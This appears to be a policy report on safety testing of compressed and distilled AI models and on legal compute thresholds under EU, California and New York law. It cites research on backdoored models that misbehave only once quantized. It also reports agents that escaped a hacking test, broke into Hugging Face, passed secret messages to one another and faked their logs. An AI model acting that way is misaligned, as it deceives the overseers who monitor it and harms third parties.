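The effects of 8-bit quantization are usually small, and a developer can usually catch the exceptions with a short regression test, which compares the new model's outputs with the old one's. Kaya found no significant change in refusal rates at 8 bits after correcting for the number of tests. At 4 bits, the option of a short test is also a good argument against repeating a full set of evaluations for every copy. But the regression test is itself a new safety evaluation, and a careless one could easily miss a real change.

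A safety test of a compressed or distilled model should compare its overall rate of harmful replies with the original's, because individual replies change too easily. In Kaya's test with a compliant start, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. A developer who investigated every changed verdict would waste a lot of time on noise.

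The test also needs enough prompts. Kaya used 562 to measure Qwen's shift. The two versions received different verdicts on 101 of them, with the 4-bit version giving the harmful reply in 68 cases and the original in 33. With 100 prompts, the split would average about 12 to 6. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so a developer might well dismiss a real problem.

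Indirect checks that take less work aren't reliable enough to replace the test. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the model's ability to predict text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kadadekar's screen, which is based on changes in the wording of refusals, flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, while clearing about half of the 45 compressed models. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same models, so it may do worse on others.

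Testers should also evaluate the exact file that people will run. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it. With open-weight models, the person who makes the 4-bit copy is often not the original developer and may never test it. Developers could help by releasing their own compressed versions, along with the refusal results for each and the prompts used to test them.

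A regression test is less useful for a distilled model, because the student should differ from both its teacher and the model it started from. Comparing the student with both can still reveal behaviour that neither of them has, but the developer also has to decide whether the student's behaviour is acceptable in its own right. Even for a quantized copy, the test only shows whether the copy is worse than the original, so it is only useful if the original was tested properly.

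If the test finds a problem, fixing it may not take much work. The simplest fix is to use 8 bits if there is enough memory. Al Hakim and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping the parameters most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a repair step during quantization that restored the safety of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one gaming chip. Distilled models may be harder to repair. Tang and Yen gave their student models further safety training. The best method made them more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unaltered one.

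## Which models do the laws cover, and which do they miss as training gets cheaper?

A developer's legal duty to test a cheaper model depends mostly on how much compute was used to train it. The laws set fixed compute thresholds, but the compute needed for a given ability is falling, so models with dangerous abilities can end up below them. Some very capable models have been below the thresholds from the start.

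### The current rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which it ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company behind it must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Companies can contest the presumption, but the duties are the same whatever their size or revenue.

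California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to frontier model developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test their models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

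Under California's law, a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, but a large developer has to run whichever ones its own framework includes. A smaller developer doesn't have to run any.

The legislators knew they were leaving a gap, and wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed. For models that the bill does cover, a developer can disregard the risk from dangerous information only if people can already get it from a source other than an AI foundation model. So if people can already get instructions for making a weapon from ten open-weight models, the developer of a new frontier model that also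 provides them still has to count that as a risk.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act uses California's revenue test. The original defined large developers as those that had spent at least $100 million in total on compute. A startup that had spent $200 million on compute but had only $50 million in revenue would have had the main duties under the original act but not under the amended one.

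Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI has proposed writing them into a federal law that would override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

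| Law | Compute threshold | Size test for main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | File disclosures, publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |

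### Fine-tuned, compressed and distilled models

California counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

Compressing a frontier model therefore doesn't take it outside the law, because a 4-bit copy of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still a product of that training run. But the developer has to publish a new report only if the copy is a "substantially modified version" of the original. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide that, so they might differ on whether 4-bit rounding counts. A price cut on an unchanged model requires no new report.

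The law is looser when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10²². The result is still a frontier model, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP on the model. On a plain reading, the startup has no duties under the law, even if its fine-tuning removed all of the model's refusals.

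SB 53 has no clause on distillation. A student model usually has its own parameters, so its developer isn't modifying the teacher, and California would probably count only the student's training run. If the developer made the student by pruning the teacher and retraining what was left, the teacher's compute would count too. Two small models with the same abilities could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their developers started from different parameters.

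New York's original act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost over $5 million. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so the clause could have applied to a company that never had access to the larger model's parameters. If a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause would have covered models with as little as about 4% of the compute in the main threshold.

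Cooley reports that the March amendments removed the clause. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought New York into line with California.

Although the amendments made New York's law easier to avoid through distillation, they also made it harder to avoid through cheaper hardware, because they removed a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million. At the same rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. If the price fell below $1.44, the run would cost less than $100 million and the original law would no longer cover the model.

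### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with C FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls g-fold a year. After t years, a developer needs C ÷ gᵗ FLOP. Setting this equal to the threshold T gives the time until someone can build a model with the ability without crossing the threshold:

t = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

If an ability first takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the compute needed falls threefold each year, that compute will drop to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in one year and to a threshold of 10²⁵ in about three. The table also shows faster rates, within the 3- to 20-fold range that seems reasonable for planning.

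| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to drop below 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to drop below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 37 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
| 20-fold | 4 months | 14 months |

Setting the threshold ten times lower adds about two years at the slowest rate but only nine or ten months at the fastest. The formula applies to developers using the best methods available at the time. Others may take longer, unless they can distil a stronger model.

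If C is already less than T, the formula gives a negative number, which means the law never covered the ability. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, is below even the EU's threshold. GPT-5 would be below California's threshold if Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is right.

Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major companies to follow soon. A year later, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most new Claude models still used less compute than that, even some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by backslashN. McCandlish reportedly confirmed in a follow-up that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, so they should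 be fairly close to the compute California counts.

Anthropic didn't name the models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus were below 10²⁶ FLOP and that the larger Mythos and Fable models were above it. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish risk assessments for most of the models it released this year, though it can still choose to. Most of these models are probably above the EU's threshold, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

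Nesov also gave an example that can be read as showing how efficiency gains erode compute thresholds. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods developed since then are three times as efficient, a developer using those methods could now match it with 10²⁶. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are right, an equally capable model could be trained right at California's threshold within months of the release of one of the year's most capable models.

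Some efficiency gains make training cheaper without moving a model across the legal threshold. California counts integer and floating-point operations alike, whatever their precision. A developer who trains the same model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can save a lot of money, but the number of operations barely changes.

### What the compute count leaves out

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, a company these laws regulate, argue that compute counts also miss much of what now makes models capable. When the EU was drafting its Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers now rely more on distillation, data generated by other models, and training models to reason at length.

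Distillation is probably the largest omission. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Regulators could count only the compute used to train the student, add the compute the teacher used to produce examples, or also add the compute used to train the teacher. The table shows how this choice could affect the total for a hypothetical student trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

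| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training (9 × 10²⁴) | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the teacher's outputs (2 × 10²⁴) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's training (3 × 10²⁶) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

According to Epoch, current policies typically count only the compute used in the student's run, although the EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data. If the teacher's outputs count as synthetic data, the EU would presume that this student poses systemic risk. But the student's developer may have bought those outputs from another company and not know how much compute they took.

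Counting the teacher's training would cause a different problem, because a tiny model that a hobbyist trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would then have a total of over 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A minimum cost for the distillation itself, like the $5 million in New York's original law, avoids this.

Training a model to reason can also improve it a great deal while adding little to its training compute count. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with additional training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch thinks the extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering.

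The usual compute count also leaves out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and anything done after release, such as giving the model a web browser or coding tools. Epoch points out that regulators could correct for better pretraining algorithms by updating the threshold from time to time. Those updates won't be enough when ability comes from uncounted compute.

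Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also say the Act's term "cumulative compute" needs clarification. A broader count would cover more models but be harder for outsiders to check.

### Checking what developers declare

Regulators can check a declared figure by estimating it in two ways. The hardware method uses the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. For example, 20,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second might run at 40% of that speed for 35 days, or about 3.02 × 10⁶ seconds:

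20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.02 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The parameter method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether chip records and the parameter method give similar estimates of training compute. If the estimate from chip records were three times as high, a regulator could ask what else the chips were used for. Reinforcement learning would count toward the training total, but failed experiments might not. The parameter method is also harder to apply to complicated training processes, so even honest declarations may not match exactly.

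Finding undeclared training runs is harder. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, and note that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing trade secrets. Efficiency gains add to the difficulty by reducing the number of chips a run needs. Completing 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,200 of the chips in the example above, but 10²⁴ takes about 320, and far more organisations have a few hundred chips than a few thousand. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would fail for the same reason.

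State regulators currently have few independent records to check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on developers, compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining. But a company that plans a pretraining run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could cross the EU's threshold months later by adding 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, so it would need to keep updating its estimate.

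### The Hugging Face attack and California's review

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The following month, a state emergency official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The published explanations suggest that the official was referring to the kind of incident involved rather than to the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

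California's AI law requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. They must also report a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The only exclusion is for evaluations designed to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* leaves out the deception requirement and says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

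OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so OpenAI arguably should have reported the attack. But the state's emergency office says SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The compute threshold could still have mattered, because an incident is reportable only if it involves a frontier model. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If both had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a deadly incident. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

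On 18 November, California published the results of a broader review of its AI safety laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the main recommendations are for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also expand incident reporting and gain powers to order emergency shutdowns and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

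None of these headline recommendations changes the 10²⁶ threshold. If the baseline standards apply to "all AI companies", the threshold would matter much less, and a small developer's cheap model could need independent testing. But legislators would first have to decide which companies and models that phrase includes. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations, starting in January.

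### How the thresholds can change

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. The Act directs the Commission to update it to reflect technological developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware is an odd reason to change a threshold measured in FLOP, since it only makes each operation cheaper.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include test results and how widely people use the model. The number of users is the legal criterion described here that is most closely connected to cheaper inference. If a model became so cheap that its use spread across the EU, the Commission would have a reason to consider designating it even if its abilities had not changed. Designation could also cover a model like Kimi K2.5, but someone has to notice the model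 and argue for designating it, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. The department can still consider the disclosure because the law requires it to assess recent evidence, and it would be strange for a report on the 10²⁶ threshold to omit it.

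The review, however, is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department therefore has good reason to respond to frontier Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but little reason to worry about a small company reproducing a two-year-old model. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour compute over capability tests, whose results come only after training.

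New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If that power extends to the definition of a frontier model, the regulator could update the definition faster than the legislature.

None of the EU, California or New York laws requires testing solely because of an efficiency gain. The EU treats such a gain as a reason to reconsider the threshold. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, whether or not the change saves compute. New York's distillation clause came closest. It would have extended the law to cheaper models because of how developers made them, but the legislature removed it before the act took effect.

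## Should the legal compute threshold be lowered, kept or replaced?

The right threshold depends on which danger legislators want it to catch. A threshold meant to find new abilities at the leading companies should rise as those companies use more compute. But one meant to keep covering an ability already known to be dangerous should fall as that ability takes less compute to train, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

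### Rising and falling thresholds

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a threshold that followed the frontier would rise at roughly that rate. A threshold tied to a fixed level of capability would instead fall by a factor of 3 to 20 a year, the range that seems reasonable for planning. The table starts both thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years from now | Follows the frontier | Follows a fixed ability (3-fold fall) | Follows a fixed ability (20-fold fall) |
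|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Under the rising threshold, a newcomer could soon copy one of today's most dangerous models while staying far below it. The falling threshold would eventually cover almost everyone. At a chip rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP costs about $17,000, which a student project could afford.

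Heim and Koessler don't think it's obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But regulators might also have reason to raise it, if they learn that the models just above it are harmless or find that cheaper compute has brought in many small companies that can't easily bear the cost of regulation. Heim and Koessler would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope. So even a threshold tied to a known danger need not fall forever. For example, once software companies have fixed the flaws that models of a certain ability can find, there is less reason to cover every cheaper model with the same ability.

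The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let a Commerce Department official raise it but not lower it. The official would have to aim to cover the models that pose catastrophic risks and exclude the rest, taking into account improvements in both hardware and algorithms. Better hardware can justify raising the threshold, because more small companies can then afford a run of a given size, but better algorithms usually justify lowering it. The official would have to report every two years on whether an increase was warranted, but if models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP became dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

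Legislators could set a separate compute threshold for each danger, so that they could lower one without changing the others. President Biden's 2023 executive order set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for general models and 10²³ for models that use biological sequence data, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

### The case for keeping a threshold

A law that requires testing has to identify the developers it covers before any test results exist. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without learning how the model works. Capability tests can't determine who must test because their results come too late, and the number of users isn't known until after release. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold spares most small companies.

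Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues that without a threshold every new model would need expensive tests, which would burden small companies. If developers released 1,000 models a year and a full set of tests cost $1 million, testing every model would cost $1 billion, most of it spent on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. If only ten of those models were above the threshold, testing just those would cost $10 million. The article proposes that every model above the threshold be tested and that the government restrict only those that turn out to pose a risk. The developer of a large but harmless model would pay only for one set of tests.

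The article assumed that new dangers would appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It suggested a threshold somewhere between GPT-4's compute and what people expected GPT-5 to use. Legislators could raise the threshold if tests at that level found nothing dangerous. This plan has fared poorly: if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed GPT-5, and tests did find dangerous hacking abilities in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

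IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish now thinks compute is a poorer guide to progress in frontier AI than outsiders expect. Compute may become an even poorer guide as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

These are good reasons to doubt the number 10²⁶, but weaker reasons to give up on filtering, since a regulator can reset a filter that misses too much. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also mentions a backup in some versions of SB 1047 that would have covered any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The article calls this a bit of a fudge, and it is, because somebody has to measure a smaller model's abilities to find out whether the law applies. But that measurement could be much cheaper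 than a full set of safety tests.

### Anthropic's proposal to lower it

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a framework written mainly for the US government. The rules would cover only developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. They would also publish risk reports at least every six months and hire independent evaluators. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, compared the idea to aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He wrote that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

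The best argument for the lower threshold is that 10²⁶ misses most of this year's Claude models. McCandlish's claim that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold kept the Hugging Face attack outside regulation is harder to accept. The published explanations of California's decision suggest that it depended on the kind of incident, and if so, a lower threshold would not have changed it.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known opponent of the change. In October, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called again for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold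 Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. He argued that the rules would burden smaller companies and independent developers, while rich laboratories could easily absorb the cost.

Other figures put the frontier much closer to Anthropic's threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ |
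|---|---|---|
| Leading models, according to Sacks | about 10²⁷ | 100 times |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (an outsider's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 times |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 10 times |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 times |

Sacks spoke four days before McCandlish's disclosure, and most companies keep these numbers secret, so he had little evidence. His figure could still be right for the very largest models, but the distance to the largest model is a poor measure for catching dangerous ones. Several of the most capable models of the past eighteen months appear to have been trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and a threshold of 10²⁶ excludes all of them.

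The last row is also a problem for Anthropic, because Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with less training compute than even the lower threshold. Anthropic says in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It also asks a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

### Would the lower threshold catch startups?

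Anthropic's size test addresses most of Sacks's complaint about small companies. A startup with $30 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no duties under the proposal, however large its model. Without that exemption, a $1 million set of tests would add a noticeable 7% to a startup's cost for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which is about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research and development, the same tests cost 0.1% of that budget.

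Sacks's prediction is most plausible in the long run. As chips get cheaper, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will become an ordinary expense for a large software company. The compute test would then exclude hardly anyone, and a company with $600 million in AI revenue might have to test whether its customer-service model could help someone with biological weapons. That would waste some money, and it is a fair reason to want an annual review with the power to raise the threshold. Still, most people would not call a company of that size a startup.

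All of this applies to Anthropic's June framework, but Sacks was attacking the October draft. The size test protects small companies only if the bill includes it. In December, McCandlish still said the lower threshold was for large developers.

Both sides have money at stake. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October. The company has also promised substantial financial backing for its proposals. Fixed compliance costs tend to favor large companies over small ones, but small developers would be exempt, so the lower threshold would mainly bind Anthropic and its biggest rivals. McCandlish says it may affect Anthropic more than most of those rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though he acknowledges that it can't see their figures. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, so he comes from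 the industry that funds the startups he wants to protect.

A stricter threshold also matters less if the duties attached to it are weak. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's October draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The government could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* and thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording that overrides state laws. A company that wanted to look strict without taking on much of a burden could well combine a low threshold with easy duties, so it makes sense to judge the two together.

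### Is compute too poor a measure to keep?

Cohere, which develops and sells AI models and would be affected by such rules, published a primer in 2024 that draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of its research lab. In it, Cohere accepts that thresholds work well in some fields. Doctors use one for low birth weight and aviation authorities use one for the risk of hitting obstacles near airports, and good evidence links both measures to harm. For AI, the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk are much weaker. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and access to tools can improve a model without a matching rise in training compute. Risk also depends on where people use the model and what safety work its developer has done.

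The primer supports this with examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B. But 8B and 180B are parameter counts, in billions, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests, so the example is weaker evidence about compute thresholds than it first appears.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misjudges what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and say that it generally shouldn't determine which safety measures a company must take. As a first filter, a threshold can include some harmless models, since their developers only have to notify the government and run tests, but it shouldn't miss many dangerous ones. Falcon 180B is an example of a harmless model that the threshold includes, and Kimi K2.5 may be an example of a dangerous one that it misses. This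 part of Cohere's criticism has held up, because efficiency gains make such misses more common every year.

Cohere also warned that developers would game the thresholds. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who deliberately stays below a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, because it uses less compute. That is true if the developer keeps the same methods, but much less true if it can use distillation to train on the outputs of a stronger model.

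Cohere's recommendations are milder than its criticism. It suggests measures to replace or supplement compute, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler also accept additional measures, and suggest pairing compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, or with the number of users to identify the most widely used. The two sides disagree more about how much to trust compute in the meantime than about what to do.

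Dean Ball, a policy writer, goes further in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that legislators face conflicting pressures. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so they have to raise the threshold to keep startups exempt. But developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a small model below the threshold can soon do what a large one does today. Ball's example was GPT-4, which he described as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important benchmarks. He thought SB 1047 was becoming outdated before it could become law, because OpenAI's first reasoning models probably fell outside it.

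Ball expected decentralised training to make matters worse. A developer can split one training run across several data centres, and might eventually use thousands. A law that counts the whole run still applies, because splitting doesn't change the total number of operations, but cheating becomes easier. If data centres have to identify any customer whose run is large enough to train a regulated model, a developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into four parts of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and stay below the limit at each site.

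Transformer argued that this was unlikely, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That was a reasonable answer in 2024, but it gets weaker as the price of a dangerous model falls, because many more groups could quietly spend $14 million, and some would have less reputation to lose.

Sacks has proposed replacing the whole approach with product liability, which would let people harmed by an AI product sue its maker. He would rely on this instead of a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe's strict liability rules begin on 9 December. Liability needs no compute threshold, so an efficiency gain can't take a developer below it. It gives large companies a good reason to test because they have a lot to lose, but it is weakest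 for the developers that falling costs bring into the field. A small company whose cheap model contributed to $1 billion in damage would go bankrupt. Victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used.

### Regulating the developer

Ball thought compute thresholds were a fine approximation of the models that the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years. If those companies are the target, a law could define them by their size, regardless of how much compute each model took. A company that spends billions on AI research would have duties for everything it makes. It couldn't avoid those duties by distilling its flagship into a smaller model, and nobody would need to decide whether the flagship's compute counts toward the smaller model's total.

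Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but their risk reports must address all the models they offer to outsiders. On a plain reading, that includes models trained with less compute than the threshold.

The choice of size test affects which companies are covered. California counts only revenue, which must exceed $500 million a year. The *FRONTIER Act* uses figures from the previous three years and imposes its main duties on companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need an assessment by a licensed outside organisation. The table applies these tests to four invented companies, assuming that each has trained a model above the relevant compute threshold and has had steady finances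 for three years.

| Company | AI revenue a year | AI development spending a year | California | Anthropic's proposal | *FRONTIER Act* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | None | $2 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Well-funded startup | $50 million | $1.2 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software company | $600 million | $200 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small developer of a cheap model | $20 million | $50 million | No | No | No |

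The laboratory in the first row could have the most dangerous model in the world and still escape the main duties in California and under the *FRONTIER Act*, because it sells nothing. A spending test alone would cover it. Anthropic's history shows how quickly a developer's spending can grow. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so it isn't the same as a research budget. But in 2023 Anthropic might well have fallen outside the test it now proposes.

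A dollar limit also becomes outdated faster than a FLOP limit, because cheaper chips reduce what a developer spends to reach a given ability but not the number of operations it needs. This hardly matters for the leading companies, which keep spending more to build better models, but it matters a lot for the small developer in the last row. That developer may be able to reproduce a dangerous model for less money each year and is exempt under all three tests. The exemption that protects startups from the costs Sacks fears also lets this developer release the model without testing it.

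## When do company frameworks and the EU code require new tests?

Company frameworks and the EU code mostly require new tests when a model's capabilities increase. A fall in cost alone seldom triggers them, though a few rules depend partly on what a model costs to run or how widely people use it.

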